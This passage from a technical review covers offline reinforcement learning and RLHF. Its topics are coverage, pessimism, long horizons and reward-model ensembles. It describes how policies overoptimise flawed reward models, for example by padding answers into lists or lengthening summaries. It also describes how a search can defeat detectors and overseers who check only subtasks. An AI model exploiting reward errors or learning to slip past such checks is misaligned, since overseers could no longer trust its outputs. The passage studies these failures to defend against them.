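Defenders of the approach can reply that a general model may have better features than any designer could write down. A model trained on the chemical literature would probably represent the fact that additives react, and so would have reason to be cautious about mixtures. That is plausible for most mixtures, but an optimising agent does not choose a typical one. If its representation misses a reaction in one mixture out of a thousand, and the agent overrates that mixture as a result, a search for the highest lower bound will tend to find it. A representation that is right on average may not be enough for an agent with an open-ended objective, which constantly searches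 among untried actions.

### Coverage in language-model training

In research on language models, density ratios remain the main measure. Huang and colleagues study models that learn from people's recorded preferences between pairs of responses, and they use the average density ratio:

C(π) = E_π[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here y is a response and π_ref is the reference model that generated the data. A short argument shows why this average matters. Suppose a learned reward model is wrong by e(y) about response y. Then:

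E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √C(π) · √E_ref[e²]

The first step rewrites an average over the new policy's responses as a weighted average over the reference model's. The second step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of its factors' root-mean-square sizes. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the reference model's responses and C is 25, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most 0.5.

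Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the ratio itself, which is equivalent to using the chi-squared divergence. A KL penalty uses only the logarithm of the ratio, so it is much more permissive. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, a KL penalty can let the optimal policy make a response about 22,000 times as likely as before. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces that limit to about 11, apart from constant factors. Their method changes one line of a standard training objective, and its guarantee depends on single-policy coverage.

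For the 200-token letter, however, √C is about 10^30, so the error bound is useless, and any realistic penalty weight would rule out the letter. The inequality must hold even for the worst possible pattern of errors, in which the reward model is wrong about exactly those responses that have become more likely. A reward model that gives synonymous letters similar scores could not be wrong in that way. A measure relative to the function class could account for this, but Huang and colleagues write that such guarantees appear to be out of reach of their techniques.

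Considering responses in groups can avoid the problem of length. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly one time in ten, and the comparison policy is the same model restricted to its correct answers. Each correct answer becomes exactly ten times as likely, so the density ratio is 10 whether the answers have 20 tokens or 20,000. The policy that always wrote one particular letter had a huge ratio because it put all its probability on that letter.

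In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a measure that benefits from this, called the coverage profile. It is the probability that a response drawn from the target policy is at least N times as likely under that policy as under the base model. N is also the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. They prove that a good coverage profile, meaning a low probability, is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence of trained models from the data grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not depend on length.

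Coverage in this sense is a measure of capability, meaning that the model can produce a good response if sampled enough times. It doesn't make the score used to select that response more reliable. Chen and colleagues also note that the profile generally can't be estimated, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. They mention an exception when the data come from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

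Sriraman and Block study best-of-N with a learned reward model, where a larger N makes it more likely that a response wins because of a scoring error. They penalise only the part of a policy's probability that exceeds M times the base model's, and prove that the resulting method does not get worse as N grows. Suppose a policy behaves like the base model except that, one time in a hundred, it writes a response that is 10^60 times as likely under the policy as under the base model. The average density ratio is then about 10^58, but the excess probability is at most 0.01.

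The paper measures performance by win rate, which is how often an evaluator prefers a response to one from the base model. It shows that, by this measure, an earlier method based on the chi-squared divergence can be arbitrarily worse than the method it proposes. Win rate is a sensible measure for a chatbot, but for an agent that runs laboratory equipment, one unusual response in a hundred may matter more than the other ninety-nine. Win rate counts that response as a single lost comparison, however much damage it does.

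Good coverage at the start of training also need not last. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study policy-gradient training, in which a model samples responses and becomes more likely to give those that score well. They measure coverage by the average number of attempts needed to produce an optimal response. In the task they construct, the base model needs at most six. During training, the expected reward rises steadily, but the number of attempts grows exponentially before the model eventually comes close to the optimum.

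Reward can rise while the best response becomes rarer, because probability moves from poor responses to mediocre ones. Once the best response is very rare, it contributes almost nothing to the updates and progress stalls. To get within ε of the best possible reward, the policy passes through a stage where it would need about exp(1/√ε) attempts to produce the best response, if we ignore constants. For ε = 0.0025, that is e^20, or nearly 500 million. This happens even when the updates have no sampling noise. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent it, since any penalty weak enough to let the policy get that close to the best reward is also too weak to keep the best response from becoming this rare.

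This is a worst case in an artificial task, although Huang and colleagues expect the same thing to happen in practice. It threatens the agent's usefulness more directly than its safety, because the policy loses access to good responses. They propose resetting the reference for the KL penalty to the most recent policy at regular intervals, which allows a stronger penalty and preserves coverage in the settings they analyse. With resets, however, the penalty only keeps the policy close to its own recent behaviour, and doesn't limit how far the reward can move it from the original base model over many resets.

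## What do long horizons do to a cautious agent?

Even when the data cover every step of a plan, small penalties for uncertainty at each step can add up to more than the plan is worth. Suppose a plan earns a single reward of 1 at the end, and a pessimistic agent subtracts 0.01 for every step. A 50-step plan scores 0.5, but a 200-step plan scores −1, so the agent does nothing, which scores 0. The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration still holds, but it only limits the agent's loss relative to the 200-step plan to 4, and that loss could never be more than 1 anyway.

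AI agents can already carry out some plans of this length. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, which measures what AI agents can do, estimated that the length of task Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time is at least 16 hours of a skilled person's work.

### How errors combine

Adding up the penalties makes sense if all the errors could go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The table compares the two calculations. The second treats 0.01 as the standard deviation of each error.

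| Steps | Penalties added | Score | Independent errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | −9.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | −99.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the second calculation, a plan has to reach 10,000 steps before doing nothing looks as good. But this applies only to a plan chosen before seeing the estimates. Suppose that at each of 200 steps the agent chooses between two equally good options, and that each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The agent picks the option with the higher estimate, which is too high by about 0.0056 on average. These errors add up instead of cancelling, so the agent overestimates its whole plan by about 1.13. A total penalty of 0.14 is much too small to offset that, but a penalty of 0.01 per step is enough.

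The total penalty also depends on what counts as a step. An agent that writes a script of 200 operations and runs it has taken one action. With a fixed penalty of 0.01 per action, the script incurs a penalty of 0.01 and the same operations done one at a time incur 2, so the agent will prefer scripts. A valid penalty would have to be larger for the script, and setting it requires working out how the errors inside the script combine.

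### Pessimism about whole models

Errors at different steps often have a common cause. Suppose the battery agent plans 200 heating steps and doesn't know whether its thermometer reads slightly high or slightly low. If it reads high, the agent loses 0.01 at each of 100 steps and gains 0.01 at each of the others. If it reads low, the reverse happens. An agent that penalizes each step separately assumes the worse case every time and subtracts 2 in total. But the thermometer errs in the same direction at every step, so the gains and losses cancel whichever direction that is. An agent that evaluates the plan under whole models of the world, each with a fixed direction of error, therefore subtracts nothing.

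If a faulty thermometer would spoil the final result once, for a loss of 0.10, the agent subtracts 0.10 once, however many steps rely on the reading. A common cause can also make things worse. If a high reading causes a loss of 0.01 at each of 200 steps, the total loss is 2, and an agent that considers whole models subtracts all of it.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, prove how much this approach can save. They analyse Uehara and Sun's algorithm, which plans against the worst model that fits the record. Apart from a constant factor, its loss against a comparison policy is at most

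√(C · Var · L / K) + C · L / K

where K is the number of recorded episodes, C is a coverage coefficient for the comparison policy, and Var is the variance of that policy's total reward. L is the logarithm of the number of models the learner considers divided by the probability that the guarantee fails. The horizon does not appear. With C = 10, Var = 0.04, L = 20 and 10,000 episodes, the expression is about 0.05 for episodes of 50 steps and for episodes of 5,000.

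Earlier proofs limited the model's error at each of the H steps and added up the limits, which brought in a factor of H. Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the fact that two predictions of an outcome's average can't differ much if the outcome hardly varies. The total reward lies between 0 and 1, so the variances from each step add up to at most 1 instead of H. Each recorded episode also supplies H observations of how the environment works, so the evidence grows as fast as the number of steps.

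The second half of this argument depends on the environment following the same rules at every step. The theorem also requires the true model to be among those considered, and the record to cover the situations that the comparison policy meets at each step. A robot walking 200 steps across a floor fits the requirement of constant rules well, because what it learns from one step applies to the next. In a research programme, step 150 may involve a reaction, a supplier or an instrument that had no part in the first 149. If each step adds a new unknown with two possible answers, the number of models doubles with every step, and L grows in proportion to the horizon. The bound then depends on the horizon again, because a longer task has more unknowns.

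### Well-covered features are not enough

Many agents learn values directly, without a model of the environment. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) study how much data such an agent needs to estimate the value of a given policy. They assume that every policy's value function is exactly linear in a known list of d features, and that the data cover those features as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary least squares works well, with squared error proportional to d/n for n samples. But even under these seemingly generous assumptions, they construct a task with H decisions on which every algorithm needs at least about (d/2)^H samples to avoid a large error.

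At each step, the task has m = d/2 ordinary situations and one special situation. The record contains only the ordinary ones, with both actions appearing equally often. From an ordinary situation, one action leads to the special situation at the next step and the other leads to an ordinary one. From the special situation, both actions lead to the special situation at the next step.

The features of the special situation are the sum of the ordinary situations' features for the first action, divided by √m. Because values are linear in the features, the special situation is worth √m times as much as an ordinary one in which the agent takes that action. That ordinary situation is in turn worth as much as the special situation it leads to. Each step back towards the start therefore multiplies the values by √m. (The special situations pay rewards that make these values consistent, but the record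 never includes them.)

At the last step, each ordinary situation gives a reward of 1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. In one version of the task the coin is fair and the value at the start is 0. In the other, the coin is biased so that its average is m^(−H/2), and the value at the start is 1. The records differ only in these tosses, so the learner has to tell the two coins apart, which takes about m^H tosses. With 20 features (m = 10) and ten decisions (H = 10), the biased coin's average is 0.00001 and the learner needs about ten billion tosses. With twenty decisions it needs about 10^20.

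The feature coefficient from the additive example is only 20 for the special situation, so by that measure the data cover it reasonably well. That would be enough for one decision, but over many decisions, a small error at the end of the task becomes a large one at the start.

A pessimistic agent with valid confidence intervals would not come to harm here. Wang, Foster and Kakade also consider an agent that first chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering the hard task. If the agent cannot rule out a value of 0 for the task, it takes the 0.5 and loses at most 0.5. The exponential bound limits how useful such an agent can be, but it becomes a safety problem if an agent calculates its intervals as though errors did not grow from step to step.

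The result no longer holds under stronger assumptions. One is that the features the policy encounters stay close to those in the data. Let C_h be the largest factor by which squared prediction error can grow from the data at step h to the situations the policy would encounter one step after the data at step h − 1. The upper bound on a standard method's squared error includes the product of these factors. Over 200 steps, a factor of 1.01 per step gives a product of about 7, but a factor of 1.1 gives about 190 million.

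The other assumption, a version of Bellman completeness for the policy in question, is that working one step back from any linear function gives another linear function. This fails in the hard task, where a wrong estimate for one step generally implies values for the previous step that no linear function fits. When the assumption holds and the features are well covered, the amount of data needed is polynomial in the horizon. An agent that can try out its own policy and observe the results also avoids needing exponentially more data, but it is no longer learning offline.

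For tasks without a fixed end, slightly worse coverage can make learning impossible. In *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021) measure coverage by how well the data represent the least-covered combination of features. With a discount factor of 0.99 and coverage only 2 per cent below the best possible, some tasks have values that no algorithm can estimate, even from infinite data.

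The problem can remain even when the record covers every reachable situation, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In their construction, no policy has a density ratio above 16, and every policy's true value function is one of only two that the learner considers. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows with the cube root of the number of situations, or about 10^10 samples for 10^30 situations.

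The difficulty comes from over-coverage, meaning that the data also include situations no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. The result holds even for a task with three decisions, so a long horizon is not the only thing that makes value learning hard. If real policies produced the data, the requirement is weaker but still severe, because the number of samples needed grows either polynomially with the number of situations or exponentially with the density ratio or the effective horizon.

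These worst-case results prove that coverage and realizability don't guarantee success, but not that battery research resembles the hard tasks.

### A billion recorded steps

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether long horizons cause trouble in practice. They used four difficult simulated robotics tasks. In one, an arm has to move eight cubes to given places. In two others, the arm presses buttons to solve a light puzzle, and in the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. For each task they generated up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount, with scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked around at random.

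They trained four standard methods on these records. One imitates the recorded behaviour, and the others also learn values. Even with a billion transitions, none solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. Success rates often stopped improving far below 100 per cent. With two cubes or a smaller puzzle, the same methods generally kept improving as the data grew, which suggests that the scripts produced useful data.

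Larger networks did not fix the problem. Park and colleagues made the network up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, which improved results on some tasks but was not enough to master the hardest one. They also tried other architectures, slower learning and five times as much training, but none of these changes worked on every task.

Park and colleagues designed the dataset to have good coverage and removed goals that might have required generalising beyond it. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the horizon and does not test pessimism itself. Its results still matter for pessimistic agents because many of them calculate their lower bounds with the same kind of recursion.

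To see how errors accumulate, Park and colleagues simulated a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 situations in a row. In each situation, one of two actions moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. They compared the usual recursion, which relies on an estimate after one step, with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before relying on one. As the lock grew longer, the one-step method got worse faster than the 64-step version.

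Both methods had similarly small errors from one step to the next, but the one-step method's values were much further from the truth, and the gap grew with distance from the goal. An agent that judged its uncertainty by how well its values agreed from step to step would be overconfident at the start of a plan, when it decides whether to begin.

Shortening the horizon helped considerably. Adding up several rewards before using an estimate improved results on many of the robotics tasks, with no change in network size. On other tasks, it helped to split the policy into one part that chose subgoals and another that carried them out. Park and colleagues combined these ideas in a method called SHARSA, which samples possible subgoals from a model that imitates the recorded data, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and then imitates the recorded behaviour that leads there. SHARSA and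 a variant were the only methods with real success on all four tasks, although they did not master them all.

### Choosing which steps to trust

Adding up recorded rewards has a cost, because it treats the recorded actions as though the new policy would take them too. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive a formula for the trade-off. If the errors from step to step are only weakly correlated, the squared error of the value at the start is roughly

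(H/n) · e² + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · A²

where n is the number of rewards added up before using an estimate, e is the typical size of an error, and A is how far the recorded actions fall short, on average, of those the new policy would take. When n is 1, the error is e√H, which for 200 steps and e = 0.01 gives the 0.14 in the table above.

Suppose the agent adds up ten rewards and e stays at 0.01. If each recorded action falls short by 0.0001, the error drops from 0.14 to about 0.05. If each falls short by 0.001, the error rises to about 0.19. The shortfalls all go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out, and their total grows in proportion to the horizon.

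Xu and colleagues therefore use the data to set the length of each training target. Their method continues through a recorded action only if the agent values it at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from a model that imitates the recorded ones. Otherwise it uses the one-step estimate. In one analysis, 77 per cent of the targets used a single step and none used more than six, so the improvement came from choosing which targets to lengthen.

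On a combination lock like Park and colleagues', this method had the smallest errors at every length. The same test is also a reason to distrust the square-root rule. As the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 situations, the square root of its length rose less than threefold, but the one-step method's error on clean data rose about a thousandfold. The errors at individual steps must have grown with the lock's length, become correlated, or both.

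The results on robotics tasks are strong, but most of the success on the longest ones came after the agent had practised online. Across six groups of tasks, the method's average success rate rose from 40 per cent after learning from recorded data alone to 74 per cent after online practice. The best fixed alternative that Xu and colleagues tested averaged 49 per cent at that later point. In the giant maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the method's success rate rose from 1 to 87 per cent with practice.

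This makes long tasks look more manageable for agents that can practise, but much less so for those that must rely on a fixed record. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on the agent's own ranking of actions. If the agent overrates a poor recorded action, it may extend a target through that action.

Another approach keeps the long horizon and drops the penalty. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train a set of models on the recorded data and maximise average reward across them, rather than worst-case reward. Earlier methods usually simulate only a few steps ahead, because errors in the model compound. Ni and colleagues often simulate between 64 and 512 steps, and stop a simulation when the models disagree too much about what happens next, instead of penalising uncertainty at every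 step.

Long simulations also make the agent rely less on the value estimate at the end, where overestimation tends to enter. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.53 after 64 steps and less than 0.01 after 512. On 33 datasets, mostly of simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. This is good evidence that long horizons do not require pessimism in such tasks. But the agent may try unfamiliar actions after deployment, which data-support conservatism is meant to prevent.

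### Who checks the joins?

For an agent that does real work, the most practical response is to keep each task short. An overseer could divide the 200-step plan into 20 subtasks of ten steps and check each result before approving the next. At 0.01 per step, the penalty for each subtask is 0.10, and each check replaces an uncertain prediction with an observation. This works well when a good intermediate result is easy to recognise, such as a program that passes its tests or a battery cell that holds its charge.

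A plan's safety also depends on what passes from one subtask to the next. If each handoff between subtasks has a 1 per cent chance of containing a hidden problem, a plan with 20 handoffs has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a plan with 200 has an 87 per cent chance. For example, one approved subtask could add additive X to a cell and another could add additive Y, so that the sequence falls outside the data even though each subtask is within it.

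In a hierarchical agent such as SHARSA, a learned value function judges how well subgoals fit together. It faces 20 decisions instead of 200, but still has to estimate how each subgoal affects everything that follows. Park and colleagues say that using two levels only reduces the accumulation of errors, and that methods like theirs assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. Sampling subgoals from a model trained to imitate that behaviour keeps each one familiar, but gives less protection when an open-ended objective calls for familiar subgoals in an order that nobody has tried.

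A human overseer could check the joins between subtasks instead, but would have to judge both whether each subtask met its specification and whether its result is a good starting point for the rest of the plan. The second judgment is a long-horizon prediction of the kind the agent found hard. An overseer who checks only the specifications can approve twenty sound subtasks that make up a bad plan. An agent that searches for the most valuable sequence is more likely to find such a plan than one that picks sequences at random, because the search favors sequences whose value the agent overestimates.

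Standardizing the handover between subtasks can reduce the problem. If a laboratory cleans, labels and tests every cell before the next subtask begins, the record can include the outcomes of subtasks that started from cells in that condition. The tests need to cover everything that affects the later steps. Engineers often know what that includes in routine production, but they may not in research, where a trace of solvent that made no difference to any earlier experiment can matter once somebody tries a new electrolyte.

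## Can a general model tell where its own estimates fail?

A research agent can account for a trace of solvent only if its model includes the possibility that the solvent matters. Every form of pessimism likewise depends on judging how wrong an estimate could be, and a general model has to do this for actions that have never been tried.

The usual test of that judgement is calibration. Suppose the battery agent gives lower bounds for 100,000 ordinary proposals, each with 99 per cent confidence. If 99,000 of the true values lie above their bounds, the agent is well calibrated. But the other 1,000 bounds are too high, and a search for the highest lower bound is more likely to pick them.

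### How selection defeats a good average

Suppose a model scores a million proposals. It scores 990,000 of them accurately, all at 0.80 or below. The other 10,000 share a feature that the model overrates, so they score 0.90 but are worth only 0.20. A detector then screens for inflated scores. It never rejects an accurately scored proposal, and it misses only one inflated proposal in a thousand.

The detector makes inflated proposals a thousand times rarer, but about ten still pass. An agent that picked a surviving proposal at random would be misled only about once in 100,000 tries. But an agent that picks the highest score will almost certainly choose one of the ten, so it still acts on an inflated score, as it would have without the detector.

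To cut the chance that any inflated proposal passes to about 1 per cent, the detector could miss only one inflated proposal in a million. A search ten times as wide, with ten times as many inflated proposals, would need a miss rate ten times lower. These figures assume that the misses are random, but an agent that can see which proposals pass can learn to write more like them.

Selection does less damage when large errors are rare enough. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. With σ = 0.05, this bound is 0.21 for 10,000 candidates and 0.26 for a million, so searching 100 times as many candidates raises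 it by only about 0.05.

The inflated proposals violate the condition on the tails. An error of 0.70 would be 14 standard deviations from the average, which a normal distribution practically never produces, yet one proposal in a hundred has it. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same condition given the search's history. They say this condition can fail when a policy keeps changing during training.

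### Ensembles of reward models

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see whether they agree. For language models, designers train several reward models on people's choices between pairs of responses, starting each from a different random seed. Each reward model scores a new response, and a cautious rule combines the scores. The rule may take the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

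The table shows three responses that an agent might consider.

| Response | Three reward models' scores | Mean | Lowest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but off-topic | 0.95, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sound answer | 0.70, 0.66, 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Padded list | 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

An agent that relied on the first model alone would choose the off-topic response. The lowest-score rule rejects it, because two of the three models see through it. But the same rule prefers the padded list to the sound answer, since all three models overrate it by about the same amount. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) states the condition that fails here, which is that at least one member must not overestimate the true reward. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a policy learns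 to maximise a reward model's score.)

It takes experiments to find out how often all the members fail together. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules against overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the "true" reward. In best-of-N sampling, the cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. When the policy was trained on the scores, the rules always reduced overoptimisation.

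Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They asked whether the members of an ensemble differed enough from each other. The members of most ensembles share a pretrained model, one that has already learned from a large body of text, and differ only in their later training on preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained each one five times on preferences, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

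The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet on two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time. Ensembles with varied pretraining also worked better than those with shared pretraining. In a summarisation task, summaries selected by a single reward model of 3 billion parameters beat the original policy's 85.3 per cent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for those with varied pretraining.

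Even the policies trained against the more varied ensembles learned behaviour that every member wrongly scored as an improvement. An assistant came to write about half of its answers as lists, though lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

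Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to where the ensemble members tend to disagree. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but they underestimate it far from the training data. During training, a policy can move away from the boundary into a region where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The penalty for disagreement is then too small to correct for their shared error.

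### What followed

Some later work made ensembles less demanding or more principled. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that designers can add to a single trained reward model, to avoid the memory and computation that several large ones require. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian ensemble to describe a set of plausible reward functions, and trains the policy on an objective that balances ordinary performance against robustness over that set.

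This kind of confidence set is the learned counterpart of the intervals in the three-option example. Some methods calculate the set analytically and optimise for its worst case. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such a set reflects the limited number of preference pairs, but not uncertainty about the representations the reward model learned in pretraining. If those representations don't distinguish a thorough answer from a padded one, the set can shrink to a single reward function that is still wrong.

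Another approach is to collect new preferences on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that reward models became more robust over successive rounds, especially when each round kept the data from earlier ones. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four, whatever the design. This approach also needs someone who can judge the new outputs correctly.

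### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab show what an ensemble can measure by splitting each judge's error into two parts. Write e_j = c + u_j for the error of judge j, where c is common to all the judges and u_j is its own. If these parts are independent and there are J judges, then:

Variance of the average judge's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u)

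The common part appears only in the first line, and adding judges does not reduce it. Suppose Var(c) is 0.04 and Var(u) is 0.01. Five judges then have an expected disagreement of 0.008, while the variance of their average error is 0.042. With a hundred judges, the variance is still just over 0.04. Now take five judges with no common error and a Var(u) of 0.05. They disagree five times as much as the first panel, but the variance of their average error is only 0.01. A policy penalised for disagreement would favour the first panel, even though its average is less reliable.

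No statistic can recover the common error from the scores alone. If every judge overrates a response by 0.5, the scores are the same as if the response were 0.5 better and the common error were zero. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case by showing that adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged.

They also calculate that a panel of J judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ is worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In their tests with real reward models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent judges. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which a panel of any size would be worth at most 1.8.

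In a test on mathematics problems, an ensemble of five judges still chose slightly better answers than single judges did and overstated the answers' quality considerably less. But none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including taking the minimum and penalising uncertainty, clearly led to better choices than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so these comparisons rest on few correct answers.

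Finding an error that the judges share requires an outside measure of quality, such as an answer key. If that measure is itself noisy, its noise can't be distinguished from a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges'. They then compared two held-out judges from different model families as outside measures. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there was no answer key and the two tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

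Certification also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on selection error that doesn't assume normal tails, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Agreement between policies

Ensembles can also work without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy directly on people's choices, making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the base policy. The change in a response's probability acts as an implicit reward. This method can overoptimise too. In Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the method's success rate rose for the first few passes through the data, then dropped significantly.

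Barla and colleagues split the preference data into subsets and train one policy on each. The combined policy weights each response by the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, apart from a correction that puts them on a common scale. If three policies give a response probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, its weight is 0.02. To produce a response, the method draws one from a single policy and accepts it with probability equal to its weight divided by the probability that policy gave it. If the first policy proposed the response in this example, the chance of acceptance is 0.02/0.20, or one in ten. When the policies have little in common, the method rejects most proposals. Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could then answer that it doesn't know.

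In the experiments, the combined policy's success rate rose and then stayed level. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat the original model in 76 per cent of comparisons, against 71 per cent for the chi-squared penalty discussed earlier. The penalty's guarantee requires knowing the process that generated the data, and designers often lack that knowledge when the responses come from other companies' models. The ensemble's guarantee does not require it and depends only on single-policy coverage.

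The proof applies to a tabular setting, in which the learner never generalises from one prompt or response to another. It also requires an ensemble of at least 3.5 · ln(|X||A|²/δ) members, where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| the number of responses and δ the permitted chance of failure. For a single prompt with 10^470 possible responses, that is more than 7,500 members, though two or three were enough in the experiments. Barla and colleagues leave the case of general policies with an unknown data source as an open problem.

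Training ensemble members on separate subsets of the data makes their sampling errors independent, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by all the data. If annotators throughout the data favour polished prose, every subset will reflect that preference, and so will the response the members agree on.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

A designer can also check whether a response resembles those on which the scoring model is reliable, instead of scoring it with several models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a technique that exploring agents use to find new situations. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network on familiar inputs. If it predicts poorly on an input, that input is probably new. The paper replaces the bonus that exploring agents get for such inputs with a penalty.

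The fixed network in their method consists of the early layers of the reward model, which turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features. The designers sample ordinary responses from the language model and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce these features. This step needs no labels or correct answers. For a new response y to a prompt x, the penalised score is

score(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

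where r̂ is the reward model's score, T is the list of features, P is the predictor's attempt to reproduce it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method then uses this score for best-of-N sampling.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 512 responses.

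| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy had reached 79.3 per cent with fewer responses to choose from, so the wider search made its choices worse. The penalty prevented most of that decline and raised the peak to 82.6 per cent. This is good evidence that a measure of unfamiliarity that takes little compute can catch errors that would otherwise distort selection. The method required no ensemble, and its benefit was fairly stable across a range of penalty strengths.

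On BIG-Bench Hard, the best policy chose answers by familiarity alone, without using the reward model. The reward model's best result across all numbers of responses, including one, was about 17 per cent, so a random choice would have scored no more than that. Familiarity must therefore have carried some information about which answers were right. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to format. The penalty favours answers in the required layout, while the reward model often gives higher scores to long explanations that don't follow it.

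The same result shows that the penalised score was not a valid lower bound on that test. A valid penalty would have been large wherever the reward model was badly wrong, cancelling its mistakes, but adding the reward model to the penalty halved the accuracy. Yu and colleagues could see that the reward model deserved no weight because they had the correct answers. The uncertainty estimate was meant to help an agent decide this in an unfamiliar field, where it would not have those answers.

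Without the reward model, the method also stops optimising in the usual sense. It returns the response most typical of the language model's own writing, which works when typical answers are often correct. The experiment used a language model with only 3 billion parameters, and every answer was checkable, so it gives little indication of how the method would rank research proposals.

The penalty measures a distance between two lists of features, so it also has no natural connection to the size of an error in reward. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty helps in a simplified linear model that assumes the reward model is exactly right in every familiar direction and wrong only in unfamiliar ones. A reviewer who overrates polished proposals is wrong in a familiar direction. Polish is common in the data, so the predictor would reproduce its features well and the penalty would be small.

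Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove irrelevant features before measuring distance. They train the reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Training favours lists that predict people's preferences and penalises any other information they retain about the response. Ideally, the list leaves out the response's length if length doesn't help predict those preferences.

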